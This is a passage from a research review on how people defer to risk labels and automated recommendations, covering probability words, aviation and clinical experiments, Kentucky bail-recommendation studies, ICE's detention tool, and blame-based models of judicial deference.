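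Other fields have tried to give ordinary words fixed numerical meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent. In the standard for US intelligence analysis, it means 55 to 80 per cent, so an event with a 60 per cent chance is "likely" in an intelligence assessment but not in a climate report. In European drug labelling, a "common" side effect affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients.

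Readers do not necessarily follow such definitions. In the cholesterol-drug survey, for instance, most people who saw only words overestimated the risk. *Selecting Appropriate Words for Naming the Rows and Columns* compared people's ratings of probability words with a US defence standard that uses five of them. On a 100-point line, "frequent" and "probable" averaged 72 and 68, while "remote" and "improbable" averaged 20 and 18. The fifth word fell between these pairs, so people's ratings distinguished only about three levels instead of the official five.

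The ratings can also differ between groups of readers. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* found a median rating of 40 for "somewhat likely", while an earlier survey found 60. These surveys presented the words without definitions, so they don't show how people would interpret them with one. Definitions can also be unclear. According to *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health*, some of the European Food Safety Authority's examples describe how often an event recurs, while others describe the chance that it happens once.

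### Descriptive and evaluative names

Hanson, Babchishin and colleagues (2017) argue that "low", "moderate" and "high" strongly influence decision makers even though people interpret them differently in different settings. Their alternative labels for the Static-99R are "very low risk", "below average", "average", "above average" and "well above average", all but the lowest of which compare the person with the average. Helmus and colleagues go further and encourage evaluators to write a level such as "Level IVb" instead of the verbal label, or at least next to it, because everyday words evoke biases and emotional reactions.

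A descriptive name such as "well above average" also still applies when the figures change. Palo Alto University's *Can evaluators be confident in the relative risk differences* reports that new data lowered the five-year rate for a Static-99R score of 6 from 20.5 to 17.6 per cent. A man with that score is still well above average, so the name can stay without anyone having to decide whether 17.6 per cent is "high".

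One reply is that a judge needs to know whether 17.6 per cent is a lot. "Level IVb" means nothing to someone who hasn't read the manual, and Hogan and Olver note that many users prefer categories to statistics. The experiments with labelled figures in the previous section give this reply some support. Descriptive names can also provoke emotion. "Well above average" may sound alarming, though more than 80 per cent of men with a score of 6 have no recorded sexual reoffence within five years.

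Calling a risk "high" implies a decision threshold, and the judge may not share the designers' threshold. The animal-health review makes a similar point about "negligible", which can sound like a decision that a risk needs no management. An evaluator can give some context without setting a threshold by writing that about 18 in 100 men with this score are known to reoffend sexually within five years, nearly four times the rate for men with a score of 2. "High" is easier to defend where a legislature or court has openly set the threshold, because the evaluator is then applying a judgement that the legislature or court had the authority to make.

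## Does advice on what to do produce more deference than information about the situation?

In most laboratory comparisons, advice on what to do produces more deference than information about the situation. The difference is clearest when the advice is wrong. People given a wrong recommendation tend to do worse than people given equally wrong information. The older evidence comes from small experiments on aviation and similar tasks. A much larger experiment with clinicians also suggests that advice produces more deference, but its design makes the size of the difference hard to judge.

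### Identifying aircraft and flying through ice

Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave 32 people an aircraft identification task. One group received status information (the computer's assessment of what the aircraft was), one received a recommendation about what to do, one received both, and one received neither. All three aided groups did better than the unaided group when the help was accurate. When it was wrong, performance dropped the least among people who had only status information, so adding status information to a recommendation did not fully protect people from bad advice.

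*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a more realistic test by Sarter and Schroeder, in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving flight simulator. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane (the small horizontal wing at the back) and four had no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Both displays were right 70 per cent of the time.

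When the information was accurate, pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid. The two aided groups together stalled in 18 per cent of cases with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information, while unaided pilots stalled in 30 per cent. Inaccurate information left both aided groups worse off than the unaided pilots, but it did more harm when it came as a command. It was also especially harmful when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

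The two displays gave pilots nearly the same information, because the right response depends on where the ice is. A pilot who fully trusted a wrong status display would have made the same mistake as one who obeyed a wrong command. Wrong commands did more harm, which suggests that pilots deferred to them more. Pilots with the status display had to choose a response themselves, which may have given them a reason to check the display against how the aircraft was behaving.

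If those stall rates held across all approaches, an aid would have to be right about 83 per cent of the time for pilots to stall no more often than they would without it. With an aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, they would stall in about 39 per cent of cases. Bragg and colleagues still see a use for commands when a pilot must act at once, as in a stall, even at the risk of an occasional wrong action. They suggest a status display when the pilot has more time or when a wrong action would be very serious.

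### What 18 experiments found

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis by members of their group. It combined 18 experiments, including the two above, to test what they call the lumberjack effect (the taller the tree, the harder it falls). This is the idea that more automation should help people more while it works and hurt them more when it fails.

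To compare such different systems, the meta-analysis ranked them by degree of automation. Other things being equal, a system ranked higher if it did more of the work at one stage of the four-stage model, worked at a later stage, or covered more stages. A recommendation therefore ranked above a diagnosis. Because the ranks show only order, they can't show whether moving from a diagnosis to a recommendation is a bigger step than moving from a partial diagnosis to a full one.

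The meta-analysis then ranked the results within each experiment, counting only statistically significant differences. Suppose people score 60, 70 and 90 with three increasingly automated aids, and only the 90 differs significantly from the other scores. The first two aids tie, and the third ranks above them. Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to +1, is 0.82 between the aids' level of automation and their results. It would still be 0.82 if the third score were 75, as long as that score still differed significantly from the other two. The method can therefore show whether results tend to rise or fall with automation, but not by how much. If a small experiment fails to detect a real difference, the method also counts those results as tied.

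| Outcome | Average tau, all experiments with data | Average tau, experiments that crossed from analysis to action selection |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 (16 experiments) | +0.68 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | −0.34 (9 experiments) | −0.90 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 (11 experiments) | Not given |

The right-hand column draws on six experiments that compared support for analysing a situation with support for choosing an action. The pattern was much stronger in these experiments, and the meta-analysis identified the boundary between the two kinds of support as the critical one. It suggested that people who choose their own actions stay more aware of what is happening and so cope better when the automation stops.

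The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments had data on performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. The researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the main results, while searching for anything that might explain differences between experiments.

In the meta-analysis, a breakdown meant that the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand, not that it gave bad advice. People can do badly at that because they are out of practice or have lost track of events, even if they never deferred to a wrong recommendation. The meta-analysis counted errors from following wrong advice under awareness of the situation, where the overall correlation was much weaker. It used the icing experiment only in the row on performance while the automation worked, although the experiment's results for wrong information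 are more relevant to deference. That experiment is a closer comparison than the −0.90 for a judge who reads a mistaken "release".

### Whether the pattern holds for experts

The engineers Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two used military personnel, one used air traffic controllers and one used the pilots in the icing simulator. Among these four groups, more automation was associated with better routine performance only for the pilots. Of the four experiments, only the one on air traffic control measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relationship between that performance and the degree of automation.

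In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. They varied how far a computer automated the crews' operating procedures. During each scenario, a pressure relief valve stuck open and the crew had to deal with it. More automation did not make crews worse at handling the failure and did not reduce their workload. Their awareness of the situation improved, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

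Wickens and colleagues reply that the valve failed, not the computer helping the crew. An aid that keeps working may well help people manage a fault elsewhere. They also question the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were but not what the readings showed. The experiment had only eight crews in each condition and no measure of routine performance. The operators reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight.

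Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They answered the complaint about sample size by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. The added data do not address the objection about the valve. Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 meta-analysis lacked experiments with real operators in complex settings, and they call its relevance to such settings an open question.

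The objection about the valve matters most for deference, because the nuclear crews never had to decide whether to follow wrong advice from a computer. The experiment therefore can't show whether experts would resist such advice. The pilots, who were also experts, did face that decision. Their results suggest that expertise doesn't remove the difference between the effects of commands and status information, but with nine pilots in each group, they can't show how large the difference is in other professions.

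### Recommendations and flags in a mental health crisis

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger experiment, with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, then chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly varied whether the summary described him as African-American or Caucasian and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

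One group decided without AI. The others saw the output of one of two versions of a language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and the other to treat all the men alike. Participants saw the output either as a prescriptive recommendation to call for police or medical help, or as a descriptive flag that marked the call for risk of violence.

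Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts were more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men. Both groups became more likely to do so when they received recommendations from the biased model. Among clinicians, the odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and about 1.5 times as high when the summary mentioned that the man was Muslim. Among non-experts, the ratios were about 1.5 and 1.7. With flags from the same model, neither group showed a significant disparity.

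Adam and colleagues also estimated how much the model's output changed the odds of calling the police, whoever the man was.

| Participants | Unbiased model, recommendation | Unbiased model, flag | Biased model, recommendation | Biased model, flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 1.18 | 3.82 | 0.99 |

A ratio of 1 means no change. For a clinician with a 30 per cent chance of calling the police without the algorithm's output, a ratio of 2.82 raises that chance to about 55 per cent. All four ratios for recommendations were statistically significant, but the only significant ratio for flags was the clinicians' 1.57. Some of the effect may be agreement instead of deference, since the same details in a summary could make both the model and the reader more likely to favour calling the police. But the two displays used the same models and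 summaries, so agreement is unlikely to explain the difference between their effects.

In *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, lead author Hammaad Adam offers the explanation that telling people to call the police leaves little room for doubt, while a description lets them interpret the situation for themselves.

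The experiment can't isolate that explanation, because the displays differed in more than their wording. The recommendation groups got a message on every call, while the flag groups got one only when the model detected a risk of violence. The ratios for recommendations therefore compare "call the police" with "call for medical help", two messages that favor opposite decisions. The ratios for flags compare a warning with no message, and participants may not have read the absence of a message as advice.

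Suppose that "call the police" and "call for medical help" moved clinicians by the same amount in opposite directions. With the unbiased model, each message would then account for a ratio of about 1.66, because 1.66 × 1.66 is roughly 2.74. The flag's ratio was almost the same, at 1.57. By this rough calculation, the missing message could explain nearly the whole difference between a recommendation and a flag for clinicians using the unbiased model.

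It explains the results for the biased model less well. The same calculation gives about 1.68 for clinicians and 1.95 for non-experts, but the flags had no detectable effect on either group. Both figures exceed the upper limits of the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the flags, which are 1.33 and 1.43. However, the calculation assumes an equal split, and "call the police" may have had a weaker or stronger effect than "call for medical help". An experiment could settle the question by displaying "low risk of violence" on the calls without a flag.

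Adam and colleagues also analysed each group separately, but finding a significant disparity in one group and not in another does not prove that the groups differ. Their published confidence intervals allow an approximate comparison. Among both clinicians and non-experts, the disparity for Muslim men was larger with biased recommendations than with biased flags, and chance would not easily explain the difference. The evidence for African-American men is less clear. Among clinicians, the disparity was about 1.4 times as large with recommendations, but the plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

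Weaker deference doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Non-experts barely responded to flags from the unbiased model either, so they may have avoided the biased model's influence simply by ignoring flags. Adam and colleagues measured whether people treated the men equally, but not whether they sent the right kind of help. A hospital that replaces recommendations with flags might reduce the benefit of a good model as well as the harm of a biased one.

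Like a risk category, a descriptive flag is not neutral. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper, makes the same point about AI systems that only provide information. In the hotline experiment, the flag appeared exactly when the model would have recommended calling the police, so the flag and the recommendation had the same cutoff.

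## Do bail judges follow a recommendation when they already know the risk level?

Kentucky judges followed the recommendation only some of the time. Most of them were already hearing each defendant's risk level when, in June 2011, the state began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Albright estimates that the recommendation by itself increased such releases by 30 to 40 per cent among defendants near the cutoff. But judges still demanded money or ordered detention for more than half of the defendants it covered.

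### What the judge heard

After an arrest, a court officer filled in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while an earlier case was pending added 7 points, and a past conviction for escape added 3. A misdemeanour conviction, a missed court date, a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a settled local address added 2 points each. The other six items added 1 point each.

A hypothetical defendant with a pending case (7 points), a misdemeanour conviction (2), a missed court date (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) has 13 points, so the officer reports "moderate". If the defendant also has no verified means of support, the total is 14 and the officer reports "high".

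The officer called a judge within 24 hours of the booking, and the judge decided in a few minutes. Albright listened to eight sample calls from 2019, in which officers gave the defendant's name and age, the charges, the risk information and the police report's account of the incident. The defendant was not on the line. Judges never heard the points, so the Kentucky evidence can't show how they would have responded to a number.

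The decision matters a good deal to the defendant. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so people who can't afford bail can't pay a bondsman to post it. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man arrested there in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

### Before and after the law

Kentucky scored defendants the same way from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, and the law took effect during that period, on 8 June 2011. A defendant with a given record had the same risk level in May as in July. A judge who knew the level and the law could work out the recommendation, so it added no information about the defendant's risk. The recommendation still affected judges' decisions, which it should not have done if they used the algorithm only to predict who would abscond or be arrested again. Albright suspects that it had this effect because judges could now share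 the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature.

Albright's data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions. High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after the law, so they serve as a comparison group. Relative to them, low- and moderate-risk defendants became about 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, from a starting rate of 31 per cent. The increase appeared at every points total from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 percentage points for defendants with a total of 0, from a starting rate of 60 per cent, and 10.1 percentage points for those with a total of 13, from a starting rate of 18 per cent.

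Some of that increase may be due to the risk levels themselves. Before the law, officers could mention the level on the call, and afterwards they had to. A judge who was first told in July 2011 which defendants were low risk might have released more people for that reason alone.

To get round this, Albright looked at defendants with no points who faced only misdemeanour charges, about 7 per cent of cases. A judge who had just heard that the defendant had a minor charge and a clean record would have learned little from the word "low". The rate of release without money bail in this group still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. This may be the most persuasive result in the study, because it doesn't depend on how many judges had been hearing the levels. Its weakness is that it compares these defendants with high-risk ones, who have little in common with them, so something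 else could have affected the two groups differently that summer.

### The estimate at 14 points

Albright's second method compares defendants just below and just above each cutoff, before and after the law. The table shows how much more often judges granted release without money bail to those just below.

| Cutoff | What differs across it after the law | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Change |
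|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 or 14 points) | Risk level and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 or 6 points) | Risk level only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The recommendation accounts for only part of the 12.7-point gap at the upper cutoff. The risk level also changes there, and the share of defendants with a previous felony conviction jumps from around 40 per cent to around 60. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation.

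That subtraction works only if judges had been hearing the levels all along. Suppose they heard them in only a share *s* of cases before the law. The earlier gap would then contain only part of the label's effect, and the subtraction would credit the rest to the recommendation:

6.2 = effect of the recommendation + (1 − *s*) × effect of the label.

At the lower cutoff, defendants who scored 5 and 6 got the same recommendation, so Albright treats the gap between them as the effect of the label alone. The gap was 9.9 points when officers had to report the level and 7.9 when they could leave it out. Dividing 7.9 by 9.9 gives an estimate of 0.80 for *s*, which implies that judges heard the level in about 80 per cent of cases when reporting it was optional.

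The label's effect at the upper cutoff is still unknown, but it can be bounded. Before the law, the gap of 6.5 percentage points was 0.80 times the label's effect plus whatever the extra felony convictions contributed. The label's effect was therefore 6.5 / 0.80 = 8.1 percentage points if the convictions contributed nothing, and zero if they explained the whole gap. This puts the recommendation's effect between 6.2 − 0.20 × 8.1 = 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Of the defendants with 14 points, judges released 16 per cent without money bail, so the recommendation raised that rate by 29 to 39 per cent, which Albright rounds to 30 to 40.

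This range does not allow for sampling error. The figure of 0.80 rests on a 2.0-point change that is not statistically significant, so the true share could be quite different. For a share *s*, the lower limit is 12.7 − 6.5 / *s*, which reaches zero when *s* is about 0.51. On these figures, the recommendation could have had no effect only if judges had been hearing the risk level in about half of cases and also ignored felony convictions, which is hard to believe of a bail judge.

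The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The first method gave an effect of 10.1 points for defendants with a risk score of 13, compared with 6.2 from the second. Albright's main estimate has also fallen across versions of the paper. McKay, using the September 2024 version, reports a 50 per cent increase for defendants just below the cutoff. The November 2024 abstract gives 40 per cent, and the April 2025 version gives 30 to 40 per cent.

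### The label had an effect of its own

Although the recommendation was the same on both sides of the lower cutoff, judges granted release without money bail 9.9 percentage points more often when the officer said "low" than when the officer said "moderate". They followed the recommendation to some extent, but they also took the risk level into account.

This effect is larger in percentage points than the recommendation's 4.6 to 6.2. But the two estimates concern different people, and a gain of about 5 percentage points is large for defendants whom judges otherwise released without money bail only 16 per cent of the time. Risk scores are also whole numbers, and each point represents some fact about the defendant, so a person with 6 points differs slightly from a person with 5. Some of the 9.9-percentage-point difference may therefore reflect facts that the judge heard on the call.

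Judges seem to have relied on the label most when they couldn't easily rank defendants themselves. Release without money bail became steadily less common as scores rose from 0 to 5, even though all those defendants had the same label, but it hardly varied between scores of 6 and 13. Albright suggests that judges can quickly recognize a nearly clean record over the telephone, but have trouble telling a 6 from a 13 when they hear several risk factors. If so, the "moderate" label concealed differences that judges might have acted on had they known the scores.

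### Why 14 and not 4?

The checklist ranked defendants by risk, but a ranking can't determine how many to release, so somebody had to choose the 14-point cutoff for the recommendation. Albright contrasts bail with housing for homeless people, which some American counties offer first to those with the highest assessed need. The number of available homes determines how far down the list a county can go, whereas judges have no fixed number of releases to grant.

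A cutoff of 2 would have made the recommendations stricter than judges' existing practice. Kentucky's legislature wanted fewer people behind bars, so it set the cutoff well above 4, the level that would have matched that practice. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), incarceration in the state had grown substantially for a decade, and by 2010 its cost was a significant burden on the state's budget.

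Under a separate programme, Kentucky automatically released certain low-level arrestees with no bail and without a judge's decision. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43 per cent and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points, with no significant change in new arrests. These effects did not depend on judges choosing to follow a recommendation, but the defendants differed from those in the study of recommendations, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

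### A short baseline and a long bill

The Kentucky evidence is weakest for the period before the law, which covers less than twelve weeks, compared with two years after it. Albright could not go back further because Kentucky had revised the checklist on 18 March 2011, raising the points for a pending case from 5 to 7 and the threshold for "high" risk from 13 points to 14. Judges in the earlier period were therefore hearing risk levels from a checklist that had only just changed. There were also few cases at the top of the scale, including only 22 with a score of 18.

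Another problem is that the "before" period began only after the bill had passed in February, when judges could already know what the legislature wanted. If they became more lenient in anticipation of the law, the difference between the two periods would be smaller, and the study would understate the effect of the recommendation.

The roughly 150-page bill also did much more than add a recommendation. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which could have changed the mix of people in jail by keeping out some of those with the most minor charges. Albright reviewed the bill, interviewed practitioners and removed the affected offences from the data, using the Louisville police department's written procedures to identify them. Other parts of the bill could still have affected release decisions. But release rates for defendants with 14 points or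 more were nearly the same before and after the law, which counts against judges simply having become more lenient with everybody.

### Why few additional defendants left jail

Stevenson and Doleac found a much smaller effect from the same reform. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial, by any route, rose from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have reached 100 per cent if judges had always followed the recommendation. Within a couple of years, the actual rate had fallen below its level before the reform.

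The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Albright counts first decisions that require no money, while Stevenson and Doleac count people who left jail, including those who paid. Combining the figures gives a rough idea of what happened to every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants.

| Per 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Released without money bail at the first decision | 31 | 46 |
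| Left jail before trial by another route, such as paying | 32 | 21 |
| Left jail before trial, total | 63 | 67 |

The calculation is approximate because the studies don't cover exactly the same cases or months, but it suggests that about 11 of the 15 extra people released without money bail would have got out anyway. Those 11 benefited by keeping their money and perhaps going home sooner, but releasing them without bail did little to reduce the jail population. A recommendation can therefore change judges' decisions substantially but have little effect on the outcome the legislature cared about.

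The later decline is harder to explain. Albright's main estimates pool the two years after the law, so they would not show whether the effect was wearing off. The release rates from Stevenson and Doleac have no comparison group, and Kentucky replaced the checklist with a different tool in July 2013, so releases may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the recommendation. The evidence for an effect in the first two years is therefore much better than the evidence for a lasting one.

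Stevenson and Doleac also found large differences between judges. Some granted release without money bail to more than 70 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, and others almost never did. The median judge granted it to 37 per cent, overriding the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Judges may still have deferred to the recommendation somewhat, because they had released even fewer people without money bail before it existed.

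### Immigration officers and miscalculated sentences

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made the opposite change in June 2017, when it stopped its automated tool from recommending release. ICE has used the tool in immigration detention decisions since 2012, and it could previously recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that releases fell by about half after the change, from around 10 per cent of all decisions to around 5 per cent.

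Once the tool could no longer recommend release for anyone, officers followed its detention recommendations only slightly less often. If they had followed the old recommendations only because they agreed with them, they should have rejected the harsher new ones much more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release against the tool's recommendation.

Albright points out that ICE's risk predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, so Hausman's figures combine the two effects. Unlike bail judges, who are independent, ICE officers answer to their supervisors, and Hausman acknowledges that this hierarchy may have given the recommendations extra weight. Officers who seemed to defer to the tool may partly have been obeying the agency. Evans and Koulish (2020), who obtained the algorithm, concluded in *Manipulating Risk* that it tied detention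 to enforcement policy instead of to risk, which makes deference to the tool hard to distinguish from obedience to the agency.

Older evidence comes from sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on the features of the case. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, used calculation errors that can give two offenders with the same characteristics different recommended sentences. According to Albright, they found that mistakenly high or low recommendations affected the sentences judges imposed when the other characteristics of the case were held constant.

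These errors are useful because they are unrelated to what the offender did. But a judge who doesn't notice the error may take a high recommendation as a sign that the case is unusually serious. The error then misinforms the judge about the case as well as influencing the sentence. The Kentucky recommendation involved no such error, and a judge who had already heard "moderate" learned nothing more about the defendant's score from the recommendation to release.

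## Why would a recommendation matter when the risk is already known?

A Kentucky judge who already knew that a defendant's risk was rated "moderate" could have several reasons to follow a recommendation to release. The recommendation might tell the judge something new about the risk, or about what the legislature wanted. It might protect the judge from blame if the defendant absconded, or make the judge feel worse about being wrong after rejecting it. Following it might also be less trouble. Most of these explanations predict more releases, so the rise in releases can't show which is right.

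### New information

Albright tests two theories. The first is that a recommendation matters only because it reveals the risk level. Releases rose among defendants whose low risk was already obvious, which is evidence against this theory.

But a recommendation can also convey information about the risk itself. Judges heard that a person's risk was "moderate" but weren't given a probability. A judge who took "moderate" to mean 30 per cent might have lowered that guess on learning that the legislature was content for such people to be released. Judges may also have changed their thresholds out of respect for the law, because they thought the legislature had the right to decide how cautious they should be. Albright's model includes neither possibility.

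People seem to respond to the reasons given with advice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI's recommendations changed moral judgements less when they came without reasons. With reasons, they had about as much influence as social pressure from other people. Kentucky's recommendation included no argument about the individual defendant, so persuasion by reasons probably explains little of its effect.

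### Protection from blame

Albright's other theory is that a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. The model counts only damage to the judge's reputation. A judge who releases someone without money bail risks blame if that person misses court or is arrested again. A judge who demands money bears some cost if the defendant can't pay and stays in jail. If the defendant pays and then misses court, the strict decision looks right and costs the judge nothing. The judge therefore demands money when

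*C*(jail) / *C*(misconduct) < *P*(misconduct) / *P*(jail).

Here *C* measures how bad each outcome is for the judge. *P*(misconduct) is the chance of misconduct after release without money bail, and *P*(jail) is the chance that the defendant stays in jail if the judge requires money bail.

Suppose the defendant with an 18 per cent risk of misconduct has a 60 per cent chance of being jailed because they can't pay money bail. Suppose also that the judge's loss is 10 units if the defendant is jailed and 50 if the defendant commits misconduct. Demanding bail has an expected loss of 0.60 × 10 = 6, and release has an expected loss of 0.18 × 50 = 9, so the judge demands bail. If a law then recommends release, the judge can point to the legislature if misconduct occurs. If that lowers the judge's loss from misconduct from 50 to 30, the expected loss from release falls to 0.18 × 30 = 5.4, and the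 judge releases the same defendant at the same risk.

In this example, the highest risk at which the judge will release someone rises from 6/50, or 12 per cent, to 6/30, or 20 per cent. The recommendation makes no difference to a defendant whose risk is 10 or 25 per cent.

A recommendation to be harsh can make a judge stricter, because a judge who releases somebody against official advice may face more blame than if there had been no advice. If the cost of misconduct rises from 50 to 75, the judge's limit falls to 8 per cent, and a defendant with a 10 per cent risk now has to post money bail. Kentucky made no harsh recommendations, so its data can't test this. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal over low bail for a person who later committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

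Judicial elections provide better evidence. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Neither the effort of overriding a recommendation nor the information in it should depend on the date of an election, so this result favours blame as the explanation. However, voters may dislike the release of a high-risk defendant whatever an algorithm recommended, so judges might have become harsher even without a recommendation.

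A score may also give judges some protection from criticism. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, describes judges using risk scores to manage their legitimacy. If a judge can defend a release by citing a low score, a recommendation adds less protection than Albright's model implies.

### Does following advice really reduce blame?

Albright's theory assumes that other people will be more forgiving of a judge who followed the recommendation. Two recent experiments tested that assumption outside the courts.

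In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let 633 Americans pay to punish people who had kept money for themselves instead of sharing it with a carbon-offset scheme. On average, they spent 5.41 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent about a fifth less (4.34 points) when the person had been advised to be selfish, and about an eighth more (6.12 points) when the person had been advised to share. It made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a human. These results may not apply to a judge who releases the wrong defendant, because the judge has made a mistake rather than a selfish choice.

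In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) used a case closer to a professional error. Participants read that a woman with ovarian cancer was harmed after a doctor gave her either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended one of the two doses. Participants imagined themselves as jurors or medical experts in a lawsuit and rated, from 1 to 7, how reasonable the doctor's decision was.

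Rejecting advice to give the standard dose seemed less reasonable than accepting it. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting seemed about equally reasonable. But a doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different dose, so these comparisons mix the effect of following advice with the effect of the dose itself. The table uses the published averages to compare doctors who gave the same dose. It shows how much more reasonable the decision seemed when the AI had recommended that dose than when it had recommended the other one.

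| Who judged the doctor | Doctor gave the standard dose | Doctor gave the nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | +0.42 | +0.42 |
| 248 German physicians | +0.24 (not significant) | +0.76 |
| 1,358 German adults | +0.30 | +0.07 (not significant) |

Following the AI generally helped the doctor, though not equally in every group. This supports the assumption behind Albright's theory, but it doesn't show that doctors consider blame when they make decisions. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI's recommendation. Yet one psychiatrist thought that a colleague who simply trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died. So some doctors may fear extra blame for departing from advice but not expect much protection for following it.

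### Mistakes that feel worse

People may also compare the outcome with what would have happened if they had followed the recommendation. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who suffers an extra loss from a mistake made against the recommendation. The loss from a needless detention, *F* as before, rises to *F* + *a* if the recommendation was to release. The loss from a release that goes wrong, *M* as before, rises to *M* + *b* if the recommendation was to detain.

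| Recommendation | The judge detains if the risk is above | Example with *F* = 1, *M* = 4, *a* = 1, *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | *F* / (*F* + *M*) | 20% |
| Release | (*F* + *a*) / (*F* + *a* + *M*) | 33% |
| Detain | *F* / (*F* + *M* + *b*) | 11% |

The values of *a* and *b* in the example come from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If the recommended action is the reference point and losses count double, then *a* equals *F* and *b* equals *M*.

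Suppose the algorithm recommends detention, but the judge learns something reassuring about the defendant and puts the risk at 15 per cent. The judge would have released the defendant without the recommendation, but now detains them. McLaughlin and Spiess call this over-adherence. The judge's own knowledge goes unused, and decisions can end up worse than with no help at all. If the judge can already see the risk score, a recommendation adds no information and only distorts the decision, so their model implies that the designer should omit it.

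That conclusion assumes that the judge and the designer agree on *F* and *M*, but Kentucky's judges and legislature evidently did not. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that when the two disagree, greater adherence to the recommendation may improve decisions by the designer's standards.

McLaughlin and Spiess also offer fear of blame as a reason for the extra costs in their model. In Albright's model, a recommendation to release makes misconduct less costly to the judge, whereas in theirs it makes needless detention more costly. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that outsiders rarely discover that a detention was needless, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved outside jail. If judges cared only about blame, *a* should therefore be small and recommendations to release should have little effect. Kentucky's recommendations had a sizeable effect, which suggests either that they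 protected judges from blame for misconduct or that needless detention troubled judges privately.

There is little direct evidence on such private feelings. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) found that people felt more regret when they went against a norm about using AI. That makes the theory more plausible, but breaking with colleagues' habits differs from rejecting a recommendation in a particular case.

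### Designing recommendations that people don't always follow

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving a recommendation less often if people follow it too readily, and giving none in borderline cases. They later tested related ideas in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), which asked 1,083 people to decide whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60 per cent of the sales applicants and 40 per cent of the communications applicants.

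| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Most accurate if followed every time | 76.2% |
| The same approach, but silent on uncertain personality types | 78.8% |
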